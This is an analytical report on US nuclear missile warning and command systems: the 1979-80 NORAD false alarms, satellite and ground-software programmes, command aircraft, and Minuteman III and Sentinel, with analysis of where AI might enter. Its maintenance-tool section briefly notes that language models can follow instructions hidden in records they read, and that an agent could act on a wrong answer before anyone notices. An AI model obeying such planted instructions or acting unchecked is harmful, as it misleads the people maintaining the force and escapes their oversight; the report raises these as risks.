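The most famous story about these alarms may describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. So does the aide's comment about that night's conference, which the National Security Archive quotes: "I monitored the call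 last night – eerie".

### Independent sensors and the people who checked them

Dual phenomenology works because satellites and radars make different mistakes. A satellite can mistake something else hot or bright for a rocket engine, while a radar can mistake space debris or, as in 1960, the moon for missiles. Few things would cause both errors at once. Suppose each kind of sensor gave one false warning of a mass attack a year, at a random time, and officers believed a warning only if the radars confirmed it within ten minutes of the satellites. A year has about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so they would believe a false warning about once in 50,000 years.

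This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but in 1979 and 1980 the faults were in the computers that combined and passed on the sensors' data. The November simulation included messages from both satellites and radars, so anyone who looked only at NORAD's display would have seen satellite and radar data that agreed.

Officers could tell the warnings were false because some sensor data also reached them directly, and they could compare it with what came through NORAD's computers. The satellites and the newer coastal radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent data by both paths to all four main command posts. But the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles sent data only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 of these missiles on 3 June, its staff could check the satellite data themselves but had to ask NORAD about the radars.

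Officers were also used to doubting warnings. In 1979 the command posts held 78 lowest-level conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 routine ones. In June 1980 officers had several reasons to distrust the display. Hart and Goldwater found that the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different information.

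The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken no irreversible step. That seems right for June 1980. According to the National Security Archive's collection, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the false alarm could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. False alarms could also weaken the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, and Brown worried that repeated errors might lead people to ignore a genuine warning.

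### Whether slow change protects

One could read these episodes as a case for changing nuclear systems slowly and testing every change, and also as a warning against keeping old equipment too long.

The false alarms are strong evidence for careful testing. Those of November 1979 and 6 March 1980 came from tests that touched the live system, and the one on 5 March came from checks on a new radar. The 6 June alarm came while NORAD was deliberately recreating a fault on computers that still fed the command posts. After the 3 June error, NORAD had hastily added software to catch any repeat, but it failed to do so on 6 June.

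The project's slow pace did not help prevent the false warnings. It was in its eleventh year when the simulated attack appeared, and delay had lengthened the period in which testing and live warning shared a system. The separate test centre, which did the most to keep test data off the screens, was one of the fastest changes the Air Force made. All six known false warnings from computers and tests between November 1979 and June 1980 came within about nine months of the new system's entry into service. Nobody can compare this with the record of the older computers, because NORAD did not log computer errors before June 1980.

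The evidence that old equipment caused the alarms is weaker than it looks. The National Security Archive refers to worn-out chips, but the investigations don't give the chip's age, and laboratory tests ruled out tarnish as the cause. GAO attributed the June alarms to a design flaw, the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's main repairs were changing the format of the line checks, tracing each message through its preparation, and giving its own staff a screen showing what the other posts received. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting crews.

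Aging equipment did make NORAD less capable and less reliable. The command was planning a way to bypass a twenty-year-old communications processor, and its command centre was not due to get an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985. GAO auditors testified that year (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*) that false events had not stopped, although later ones do not seem to have set off alerts.

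Hart and Goldwater blamed government computer-purchasing rules, which treated missile warning systems much like payroll systems, and said that equipment was usually obsolete before it came into use. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. NORAD planned to have the next replacement fully working in 1988, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years no phase of five modernisation programmes was operational. In 1991 GAO reported that the Air Force had underreported the cost to Congress by at least $360 million and was postponing some requirements to stay on schedule.

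### Errors that look plausible

The failed chip's output in June 1980 was nonsense, so the warning was easy to dismiss. A learned model that misread its data would be more likely to show a plausible number of missiles on plausible paths, and to show the same picture at every command post, so officers would lose two of the clues they had in 1980.

Fixed rules can also produce plausible errors. In October 1979, five weeks before the simulated attack, a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit. Neural networks are prone to a similar fault. Horowitz and colleagues note that an attacker can craft false data that such a network will misidentify with high confidence. People may also defer to a system that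 is usually right.

Learned models could help with some of this. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to recognise unusual readings caused by faulty equipment, and companies are already developing machine learning to weed out false missile tracks. Such a model might have flagged the June messages, but so would a simple comparison of what NORAD's computers put into a message with what came out, which is roughly what NORAD added. That check works because the right answer is known exactly, and there is no equivalent check on a model's judgement that a track is a missile.

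NORAD failed to reproduce the November fault. Engineers could reproduce an AI model's mistake by saving the input and running it again on the same software, but that would not show them which other inputs would cause mistakes.

The safeguard that worked in 1979 would still work if officers could see satellite and radar data that had not passed through the model. If the model merged the two into a single assessment and officers lost the direct displays, an error in the model would look like agreement between independent sensors.

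Training a model to recognize a mass nuclear missile attack would also be difficult. No country has ever launched one, so developers would have to rely largely on simulations. The data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was such a simulation, and a model trained on similar ones would probably have classified it as a real attack.

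## Missile-warning satellites and their ground software

The United States takes decades to replace its missile-warning satellites. The software that turns their data into warnings runs mostly on the ground, and the Space Force plans to update it every year. AI could therefore be added to missile warning long before the next satellites are all in orbit.

### Three generations of satellites

In 1970 the US military launched the first Defense Support Program satellite to watch for the heat of rocket engines. It orbited about 36,000 kilometres up, in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays over the same region as the Earth turns. The programme eventually launched 23 satellites (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The later ones cost about $400 million each. The satellites detected Iraqi missile launches in 1991, but their sensors could also pick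 up forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

The last satellite launched in 2007 and failed the next year, and the Pentagon cancelled plans for a 24th. The Space Force retired the remaining two in September 2026, after at least 19 years in orbit.

By then, their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, had served alongside them for about 15 years. The Air Force began that programme in 1996 and hoped to launch the first satellite in 2002, but did not launch it until 2011. The programme's cost roughly quadrupled, to about $19 billion. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the system has six satellites plus sensors on four host satellites.

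The third generation is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, or Next-Gen OPIR. In August 2018 the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a contract to launch the first satellite in 2023, according to *Sprint toward new missile-warning satellites begins with first contract award to Lockheed* (Insinna, 2018). The sensor payload arrived in August 2024, 13 months late, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the payload subcontractor had run about $340 million over cost, which it attributed to complex software and engineering problems. After tests of the flight software turned up many anomalies, the subcontractor hired more testers and began working around the clock, seven days a week.

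Lockheed finished the satellite in January 2026, only four months late by the latest schedule, but then it had to wait for a rocket. A launch backlog had moved its launch from late 2025 to March 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2025). After a Vulcan rocket suffered a booster anomaly in February, *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (Breaking Defense, 2026) listed the satellite among those most likely to slip or move to another rocket. By July, GAO gave October as the earliest launch date. Vulcan suffered another anomaly on its return to flight on 15 November, according to *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch* (Jewett, 2026). If the satellite is still waiting for a Vulcan, it is unlikely to launch in 2026.

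The programme also includes two satellites in polar orbits to watch the far north. In April 2026 the Space Force proposed cancelling them and relying on newer satellites in lower orbits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program* reports that the Space Force had already spent more than $3 billion on them. Legis1 reports that existing law prohibits pausing or cancelling the OPIR programmes, so the decision may rest with Congress.

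### Many satellites in lower orbits

In 2024 the Air Force's head of space acquisition called Next-Gen OPIR a "bridge" to a newer system, according to the Congressional Research Service. The newer system will have many satellites in low orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres, and others in medium orbit, between there and geosynchronous orbit. An enemy would find dozens of satellites harder to destroy than a handful. Because they will be closer to Earth, they should also be better at tracking manoeuvring hypersonic missiles.

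The Space Force requested $6.4 billion for research and development on all its missile-warning satellites in fiscal year 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Nearly $5 billion of that is for satellites in low and medium orbits, $1.7 billion more than the year before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget*. The request for Next-Gen OPIR is $1.5 billion, up from $1.4 billion, according to ExecutiveBiz, a contracting news site.

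The dates below come from GAO's assessment. For three of the programmes, the assessment also gives the software cost in dollars and as a share of the total cost, and the totals are calculated from those two figures. The figure for the polar programme is the value of its two contract phases.

| Programme | Satellites | Earlier date for first launch | Date in July 2026 assessment | Approximate cost |
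|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, geosynchronous | 2 | 2023 | October 2026 at the earliest | $6.0 billion |
| Next-Gen OPIR, polar | 2 | September 2028 | September 2028, if not cancelled | $4.1 billion |
| Medium orbit, first batch | 12 | September 2026 | May 2027 | $2.8 billion |
| Low orbit, first tracking batch | not given | April 2025 | May 2026 at the earliest | $2.8 billion |

The newer programmes have also slipped, but by 8 and 13 months, compared with more than three years for the first Next-Gen satellite. Common problems, such as parts shortages and trouble fitting components together, caused the delays.

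The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, buys the low-orbit satellites in batches called tranches. It plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years and to replace each tranche about five years after launch, according to GAO (2026). It awarded contracts for the third tranche's tracking satellites in December 2025 and expects to start launching them in spring 2029. A processor chosen at the award would thus be about eight or nine years old when the satellite retired, less than half the age of the electronics on the last Defense Support Program satellites.

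Short replacement cycles would remove much of the protection against rapid change that long-lived hardware provides. Every two years, officials could ask for a processor able to run a small learned model in orbit, without waiting for a whole generation of satellites to wear out.

The agency will learn from each tranche more slowly than the two-year cycle suggests. According to GAO, the agency expects the first operational demonstration of the first tranche's tracking satellites in January 2027. That is 13 months after the third tranche's contracts were awarded and less than six months before the second tranche starts to launch. The fourth tranche's contracts are the first that could reflect what the agency learns, and that tranche will launch in about 2031 if it follows the same pattern. In-orbit checks are getting faster, however. According to *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1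 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026), they started slowly for the first tranche but were going much faster by August on the satellites launched in July.

Delays also matter more when satellites have short lives. Thirteen months is more than a fifth of a five-year life, so a replacement that late could leave a gap in coverage. In July the agency awarded $1.75 billion for more tracking satellites, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Space Force agency awards tech companies $1.75 billion contract*.

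### Fixed hardware and changeable software

Nobody can replace a telescope, detector or processor on a satellite 36,000 kilometres away. The medium-orbit programme told GAO that it cannot replace these parts on its satellites either, although it can fit different telescopes to different satellites before launch. Operators can upload new flight software, but only if the onboard processor can run it. A satellite launched in 2027 would therefore still carry its original electronics in the late 2030s if it lasted as long as its predecessors.

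The satellites send their readings to ground stations, where most of the interpretation takes place and where engineers can change both the computers and the programs. A ground team could run a learned model on data from a satellite launched in 2011, so AI in missile warning does not depend on new satellites.

The Space Force's new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), should serve both existing and new satellites. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) calls it "long-troubled". According to Defense Daily, GAO warned early in the Next-Gen programme that the ground system might not be ready for the first satellite. In 2023 the Space Force split FORGE into smaller pieces, which have since progressed at different speeds.

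The slowest piece is the command and control software, which operators use to steer the satellites and monitor their condition. Four companies won first contracts of $9.75 million each in November 2023, and one of them, now part of BAE Systems, won $151 million for the next phase in March 2025. Officials expect to finish this software in 2028, five years after the Next-Gen satellite was supposed to launch. Lockheed and the Space Force have had to build an interim system for that satellite, and will have to replace the interim system when FORGE is ready.

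The data processing software, which turns sensor readings into warnings, is further along. The Air Force gave Raytheon, now RTX, a $197 million contract for its underlying framework in 2020. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the new computers in April 2024 and the new processing software in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. That 17-month gap is somewhat longer than the yearly update interval an official described to DefenseScoop (2025). In April 2025 Space Systems Command (2025), which buys the Space Force's equipment, gave the software company SciTec a $259 million contract to extend the processing software. By October 2026 SciTec had added infrared data from another source in geosynchronous orbit, according to *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026).

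The government owns the framework, and different companies can write applications for it. In principle, a learned model could be added as another application without changing the command and control software. The technical wait would then be one or two years, although the approvals could take longer.

Ground software can still fail as badly as hardware. The Space Force spent years on a new ground control system for its GPS satellites and formally accepted it in July 2025, but found extensive problems when it tested the system with the rest of GPS. It terminated the programme in April 2026 and decided to improve the old system instead. FORGE reduces this risk because it is divided into smaller pieces, so one can fail without causing the others to fail.

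In its 2025 budget, the Space Force moved the money for a mobile version of FORGE to higher priorities. The mobile version could have kept working after an attack on the fixed sites. An official told Breaking Defense that the plan for a survivable replacement was "still conceptual in nature". Any AI in the fixed system would therefore be most useful before an attack or in its first minutes.

### From a hot spot to a warning

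Each detector in the satellite's sensor measures the brightness of a patch of the Earth, and the software first looks for patches that have suddenly become brighter than their surroundings. A low detection threshold catches faint missiles but also lets in more clutter. The threshold will matter more with the Next-Gen satellites, since The Cipher Brief quotes GAO as expecting them to be more sensitive than the current ones.

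The software then has to reject everything that isn't a missile. Sunlight glinting off high clouds, ice or water can briefly look like a rocket engine. But a glint depends on the angles between the sun, the surface and the satellite, so it usually fades or drifts as they change, and a second satellite elsewhere would probably not detect it. A fire stays in one place, while a missile speeds up along a smooth path and changes brightness in a characteristic way as it climbs into thinner air and drops its stages.

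Engineers can write rules for these differences by hand or train a model on recorded examples. This step suits a learned model best because real examples are plentiful. Countries launch hundreds of space rockets a year and test many missiles, and glints are much more common than launches. Companies are already developing such filters.

The software then estimates the missile's track. One satellite can measure a missile's direction but not its distance, so two satellites have to triangulate its position. With only one, the software compares the changing direction and brightness with stored profiles of known missile types. A learned model might do this better for an unfamiliar missile, but it might also confidently match the missile to the wrong type. Once the engine stops, the software predicts the rest of the flight mostly from physics, so a learned model has much less to add.

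Finally, the system combines data from several satellites with radar and passes the result to the integrated warning network, whose officers judge whether an attack is under way. Space Systems Command says that the ground system must fuse data, process it quickly and get it to US forces and allies. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) of the Institute for Security and Technology expect AI to help here, and suggest that it could reduce false positives, confirm threats faster and distinguish warheads from decoys. They infer this from official priorities rather than from a system in service.

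Space Operations Command said the processing software it accepted in 2025 is more accurate, faster and more automated, but did not say whether any of it uses learned models. The public evidence therefore shows that filters are in development and that analysts expect AI in fusion, but it does not confirm that either is in operational use.

### Why a second sensor matters more than a better filter

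Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good sensor will produce far more false warnings than real ones. Suppose that the chance of a mass missile attack on the United States is one in a thousand per year, and that a satellite system would certainly detect it but also gives one false warning of such an attack per year. Over 1,000 years there would be, on average, one real attack and 1,000 false warnings, so only about 0.1 per cent of warnings would be real.

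If *a* is the yearly rate of attacks and *f* the yearly rate of false warnings, and both are small relative to the number of times a warning could occur, the chance that a warning is real is *a*/(*a* + *f*). When this chance is about 0.1 per cent, reducing *f* tenfold raises it only to about 1 per cent.

If a radar network that also gives one false warning a year is added, and officers believe a warning only if the radars confirm it within ten minutes, the satellites and radars would agree by accident about once in 52,600 years. This assumes that their errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

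| System | False warnings | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| Satellites with a filter 10 times better | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
| Satellites with a filter 100 times better | 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| Satellites and radar, independent errors | 1 in 52,600 years | 98% |
| Satellites and radar, plus one shared fault a century | about 1 in 100 years | 9% |

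The radar helps so much because an accidental match requires two rare errors within the same ten minutes, while a filter makes only one of them rarer. The last row, however, involves a fault that affects both kinds of data, such as an error in the computers that combine them. If such a fault occurred even once a century, the chance that a warning was real would fall from 98 to 9 per cent, and a filter ten times better would make almost no difference. Faults at NORAD produced false warnings of a mass attack on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, so one a century is not a pessimistic assumption.

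A learned model that merged satellite and radar data could introduce a fault that affects both, whereas one that filtered satellite data before the radar check could corrupt only the satellite data. Adding satellites helps with glints because they look from different angles, but it won't solve the problem of shared faults, since the satellites all detect the same kind of light and may send their data through the same software.

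Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack also has drawbacks. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which may take many minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves little time to wait. If both sensors must agree, a failure of either could hide a real attack. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of detecting one, both would do so only 81 per cent of the time. A better filter is most useful in the minutes before radar can detect the missile, when commanders may already be moving crews and aircraft on the satellite data alone.

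A warning is also more likely to be real in a crisis. If officers put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 per cent, and the chance of a false warning that week is about 1.9 per cent, a warning from the satellites alone would have a 34 per cent chance of being real. The tenfold better filter would make a false warning ten times less likely, but it would also give officers reason to put the chance that a warning was real at 84 per cent, so they would have more reason to believe a false one. The filter is still worth having, provided that officers keep waiting for the radar.

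### What delay costs

Slow software upgrades delay the filter as well as the risky fusion model. Suppose a learned filter would cut the satellites' false warnings from one a year to one every two years. If the new processing software had been ready in 2023, when the first Next-Gen satellite was meant to launch, engineers could have started adding a filter then rather than after September 2025. That delay of about two years would have led to about one avoidable false warning. In peacetime, officers would probably have dismissed it when the radars showed nothing, but during a war or a severe crisis it could have mattered much more.

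Testing could take longer than writing the software. The Space Force could run a new filter alongside the existing one, on the same live data, without letting the new one send warnings. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new filter produces fewer than one false warning in ten years, testers would need about 30 years without one. Replaying old recordings would be quicker. But even if the Space Force had kept all its data from the current satellites since 2011, 15 years without a false warning would only show a rate below about one in five years. That result would also be valid only if the engineers had not trained the filter on those recordings. Testers would learn faster by counting how many ordinary glints each filter lets through.

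Engineers have no archive of recordings from the Next-Gen sensors for training a filter. The new sensors are more sensitive, so they will probably pick up more faint signals to sort, and engineers can only simulate the data until the first satellite is in orbit. Each launch delay therefore also delays the recordings they need for training and testing.

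## Command aircraft and missile launch centres

Hardware limits how quickly command aircraft and underground missile launch centres can be upgraded. The aircraft must carry their computers on board, and the launch centres must stay in constant contact with their missiles. Replacing both will take the United States well into the 2030s. Missile-warning software is easier to change because it runs mostly on the ground, so engineers can update it without modifying the satellites.

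### The flying command posts

The E-4B is a Boeing 747 that the Air Force fitted out as a command centre for the president and the secretary of defence to use if an enemy destroys the centres on the ground. The design goes back to the E-4A, which the Air Force received in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service. All four E-4Bs fly from Offutt, the Nebraska base where technicians maintain SACCS.

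In April 2024 the Pentagon gave Sierra Nevada Corporation the contract for a successor, the E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center, which the company is building from second-hand 747-8 airliners. *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026) lists four aircraft for operations and a fifth for development, and reports that a multi-year test campaign began in August 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* reports that General Davis told the Senate the $13 billion programme should deliver its first aircraft to Offutt in the early 2030s. At least six years will pass between the contract and the first delivery, even though the airframes already existed. Most of that time goes into installing, shielding and testing the equipment inside.

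The E-6B is a smaller aircraft derived from the Boeing 707. The Navy first received it in 1989 and updated it in 1998. On its Take Charge and Move Out (TACAMO) mission, the crew relays orders to submerged submarines. On its other mission, Looking Glass, it carries a STRATCOM staff who could take over if an enemy destroyed the ground command centres. That staff can also launch land-based missiles by radio through the Airborne Launch Control System. The Navy is extending the aircraft's life to fiscal year 2038.

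The Pentagon is splitting the two missions. TACAMO will go to the E-130J, a modified C-130J cargo plane that weighs about half as much as an E-6B when fully loaded. The Navy awarded the development contract in December 2024, three months after an independent assessment noted that fitting all the equipment together would be complex. By July 2026, GAO reported, the Navy had put off its production decision by about a year. Contractors were modifying existing equipment to make it light enough for the smaller aircraft.

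GAO also criticised the Navy for setting very detailed requirements before development began. Officials said they could not deliver anything that fell short of those requirements, so crews will not get a simpler first version to use while engineers improve it. The programme office disputed this, but gave GAO no documents to support its account.

Looking Glass has no chosen successor. In November 2025 the deputy secretary of defence made the Air Force, instead of the Navy, responsible for replacing it. The next month the Air Force invited companies to discuss a "Looking Glass-Next" programme. Congress held back some of the Air Force's money until the service submitted an acquisition strategy. When Gebara testified in April 2026, the Air Force was still in the early stages of planning and working out requirements.

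That leaves little time before the E-6B retires. GAO found that major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Twelve years from the November 2025 decision is November 2037, which falls in fiscal year 2038. The Air Force could move faster than average by choosing an existing aircraft, but it did that for the E-4C, and the first one will still take six years or more.

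### The satellite terminals

All these aircraft need terminals that work with the military's hardened communications satellites. The Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals programme covers both command posts and bombers. Gebara said the Pentagon moved from the old Milstar satellites to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites in 2025, 15 years after the first of the new satellites reached orbit. In 2015, GAO found that the bomber terminals were several years late. General Cotton said in 2024 that fielding was nearly complete, but he was referring only to the command post terminals, so his statement doesn't show when the bombers will get theirs.

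The Space Force has already started work on the successor constellation, Evolved Strategic SATCOM, and requested $1.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2026. An E-4C delivered in the early 2030s will probably outlive today's satellites, so either its terminals will have to work with both generations or the Air Force will have to replace them during the aircraft's life.

### Minuteman III and its launch centres

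The Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and intended it to serve for ten years. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) describes a system of 450 underground silos with no crew on site, connected by buried cables to 45 launch control centres. Two officers are on duty in each centre around the clock and are responsible for ten silos. The force keeps 400 missiles on alert and leaves the other 50 silos empty.

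The Air Force has replaced many parts of the launch equipment, so not all of it dates from 1970, but some of what remains is old enough to cause unusual problems. Stassis (2026) reported in *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers* that at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, the Air Force found traces of polychlorinated biphenyls on kits for testing the missiles' communications and stopped using the kits. The United States banned the manufacture of these toxic chemicals in 1979.

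The Air Force had planned to retire the missile in 2036 but is now studying how to keep it until 2050, which the programme office concluded is feasible. Officials told GAO that the missile itself is performing well, but they were less sure about the electrical equipment on the ground, where diodes, resistors and capacitors could wear out. Each flight test also uses up a missile's parts. In 2020 the secretary of defence let the Air Force fly fewer tests each year to save parts, and the programme office now expects to need tests until 2045.

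Keeping Minuteman III in service means buying new electronics. In May, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center (2026), which manages the missile programmes, asked companies how to extend the guidance system's life to 2050 and listed the flight computers among the parts of interest. The Air Force spends over $2 billion a year operating and sustaining the missile, including ten investment programmes, according to The Cipher Brief.

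### Sentinel's cost and schedule

Sentinel will replace the missile and the ground system, including the launch centres. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by at least 37 per cent, which broke a limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy Act. After a breach that large, the Pentagon must either certify that a programme should continue or end it. The estimated total cost later rose by about 81 per cent, from $78 billion to at least $141 billion.

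The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024 but withdrew its approval for the programme to enter full development. It blamed an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering and an industry that had lost much of its ability to build such missiles. It also judged the Air Force's management structure too weak for a programme of that size. Officials hope to regain the approval by the end of 2026.

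Officials say the missile is not the main cause of Sentinel's cost and schedule problems. According to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026), the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure but found it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig new silos, and it now plans 450, one to replace each old silo. Up to 120 could be on land the Air Force doesn't own, so it has started an environmental review to supplement the one it finished in 2023. Better software will not speed up the land purchases, environmental review or construction.

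GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), published in February, also noted that the Air Force and the contractor had not finished the software design or agreed how to measure progress. Officials worried about whether the contractor could complete the work in time. By July, about 18 per cent of the code was complete, according to GAO's annual assessment. The amount of code had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had turned to working out what the software must do. AI coding tools could help with the remaining 82 per cent, but they would help much less while the team was still settling its requirements.

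GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. Two months later General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that a pad launch would happen in 2027. Either the Air Force had brought the flight forward or the two dates refer to different tests.

| Item | In service since | Earlier plan | Present plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B command post | 1970s, about 50 years | E-4C contract awarded April 2024 | First E-4C in the early 2030s |
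| E-6B, submarine relay | 1989, 37 years | E-130J production decision about a year earlier than now | E-6B flies until fiscal 2038 |
| E-6B, Looking Glass | 1989, 37 years | Navy responsible for replacement until November 2025 | Air Force programme with no chosen design or delivery date |
| Satellite terminals for command posts | Not given | First new satellite launched August 2010 | Nearly all fielded by February 2024 |
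| Satellite terminals for bombers | Not given | Several years before the dates GAO examined in 2015 | Not given |
| Minuteman III and its launch centres | 1970, 56 years | Retire after 10 years, later in 2036 | Possibly in service until 2050 |
| Sentinel, first flight | Not yet | About 2024 | 2027 or March 2028 |
| Sentinel, first capability | Not yet | 2029 | Early 2030s |

### Running two missile systems at once

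During the changeover, Global Strike Command will have to take silos out of service one group at a time while keeping enough missiles on alert. GAO found in 2025 that the command had written several transition plans but had no plan for managing the risks. Officials said they handled risks through nine separate forums, each producing its own documents. GAO recommended a single register that describes each risk and tracks what the Air Force is doing about it, and the Pentagon agreed. Such a register might help because the job is so large. The Sentinel Systems Program Office's master schedule has more than 70,000 lines.

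Staffing is as much a constraint as equipment. In January 2025 the command estimated that it would need 19 per cent more launch officers in 2028, their busiest year, and 10 per cent more maintainers in 2029. It takes about six years to fully train a missile maintainer, so the extra maintainers for 2029 would have had to start in 2023, before the cost breach. Sentinel's delay gives the Air Force more time to train them, but it also means training more people on a system that is going out of service.

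Before it can train security forces, the Air Force has to test a replica of the new launch site at a facility in Utah and then rewrite its security rules. Construction of the facility had not begun in 2025. Officials said that the tests, the new rules and the training could each take a year or more.

A mixed force could also create mistakes that neither system would produce alone. STRATCOM will have to send the same order to two kinds of launch centre with different equipment and procedures. Global Strike Command plans to assign each launch officer to only one system, which should reduce confusion. Engineers will also test new links close to a working nuclear force, so they will need a separate test network, as NORAD did in 1979.

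### An AI tool for maintenance records

The Air Force is looking for AI to help maintain the Minuteman III launch system while it awaits an upgrade. *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (Breaking Defense, August 2026) describes a notice to industry published on 24 July. The Minuteman III programme keeps its important data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, so staff spend many hours combining records by hand, for example to judge when a part will need replacing. The Air Force wants an AI agent that would combine design drawings, maintenance data and other sources in one interface in near real time.

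Earlier attempts to build a central system had failed. The first phase would cover only sensitive but unclassified information, and secret data might be added later. The notice gives the AI no role in launching missiles.

The notice is a much earlier step than the headline suggests. According to a summary of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, it was for market research only, not a request for bids, and came with no funding or promise of a contract. The centre wanted to know which companies could design, build, test and install such a tool, and attached a draft description of the work. Breaking Defense gave a deadline in August, while the summary gives 8 October, so the centre probably extended it.

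The two accounts also describe the software differently. Breaking Defense calls it an agent, which usually means software that can carry out several steps by itself. The summary describes a tool for querying, assessing and displaying technical data. A tool that only reads records can give a wrong answer, but an agent that can also change records, order parts or schedule work could act on that answer before anyone notices.

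Other support work is further along. Before the July notice, the Pentagon had awarded $31 million to Air, a software company formerly called Govini, to map the missile force's suppliers and identify where parts could run short. For nuclear command equipment, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center asked companies about a cloud-hosted maintenance system able to hold secret data, in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025). The notice's summary does not mention AI, but the Air Force wanted software interfaces that would let other programs exchange data with the system, which would make an AI tool much easier to add later.

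### How maintenance software could affect the force

A good maintenance tool would help positive control. If it warned that a type of capacitor was failing sooner than expected, the Air Force could order replacements before launch centres lost power or contact with their missiles. The tool might also find connections that people had missed because the relevant records were in different systems.

The main danger is that one mistake could affect the whole force. Suppose technicians at each of the 45 launch centres separately judge how long a part will last, with a 1 per cent chance at each centre of overestimating it badly. On average, 0.45 centres would have the problem, and the chance that ten or more would have it at once is less than one in a billion. If all 45 instead relied on one AI assessment with the same 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the average would still be 0.45, but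 there would be a 1 per cent chance that every centre had the problem.

In practice the difference would be smaller. Technicians already share manuals and engineering estimates, so their errors are not fully independent. Regular inspections would probably catch many failures, and aircraft can launch the missiles if the underground centres can't. The Air Force could also limit the damage by replacing parts at different bases at different times. Still, the more labour an AI tool saves, the further its errors would tend to spread.

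Minuteman III depends on a limited stock of old parts, so a tool that recommended replacing good ones too early would also do harm, by using up spares the Air Force needs until 2050.

The tool would also be attractive to spies. Someone who broke into the new interface might get most of the information now spread across the 60 systems. Details that are harmless separately can reveal secrets when combined, such as which silos have weak equipment. Language models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in the documents they read, so someone able to add a note to a maintenance record might be able to change the information the tool gives its users.

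None of this lets an intruder launch a missile, as long as the tool is not connected to the launch equipment. The effects on nuclear risk are likely to be modest, and the benefits may well outweigh the harms. But the tool could arrive years before Sentinel's launch centres, and the Air Force could start using it without changing anything underground.

### What the new designs fix in place

The Air Force planned to use Minuteman III for ten years and may end up using it for eighty. It expects Sentinel to last into the 2070s. Engineers' decisions in the next few years could therefore shape how the force uses AI long after today's AI models are out of use.

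A launch centre's room, power and cooling are hard to expand once it is underground. The Air Force began building a full-scale silo prototype in Utah in February 2026, and the silo and launch centre designs were still unfinished in July. If the final design includes enough sensors on pumps, power supplies and electronics, a later AI model could use their readings to predict failures. If it doesn't, the Air Force would have to open 450 silos one by one to add them.

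Cables are less likely to be a limit. The programme has run a pilot to test ways of laying optical fibre, which can carry far more data than copper. Fibre would have more than enough capacity for both the short coded messages that carry orders and a stream of sensor readings.

The direction of data flow matters more for safety. Engineers can connect the silo's sensors to a support network through a device that physically passes data only one way. A model on the support network could then analyse the missiles' condition but could not send anything back. An ordinary two-way link that relies on software to block unwanted commands would allow more, including remote repairs, but a software error could open a path to the launch equipment. A one-way link is also hard to reverse later, which is an advantage here.

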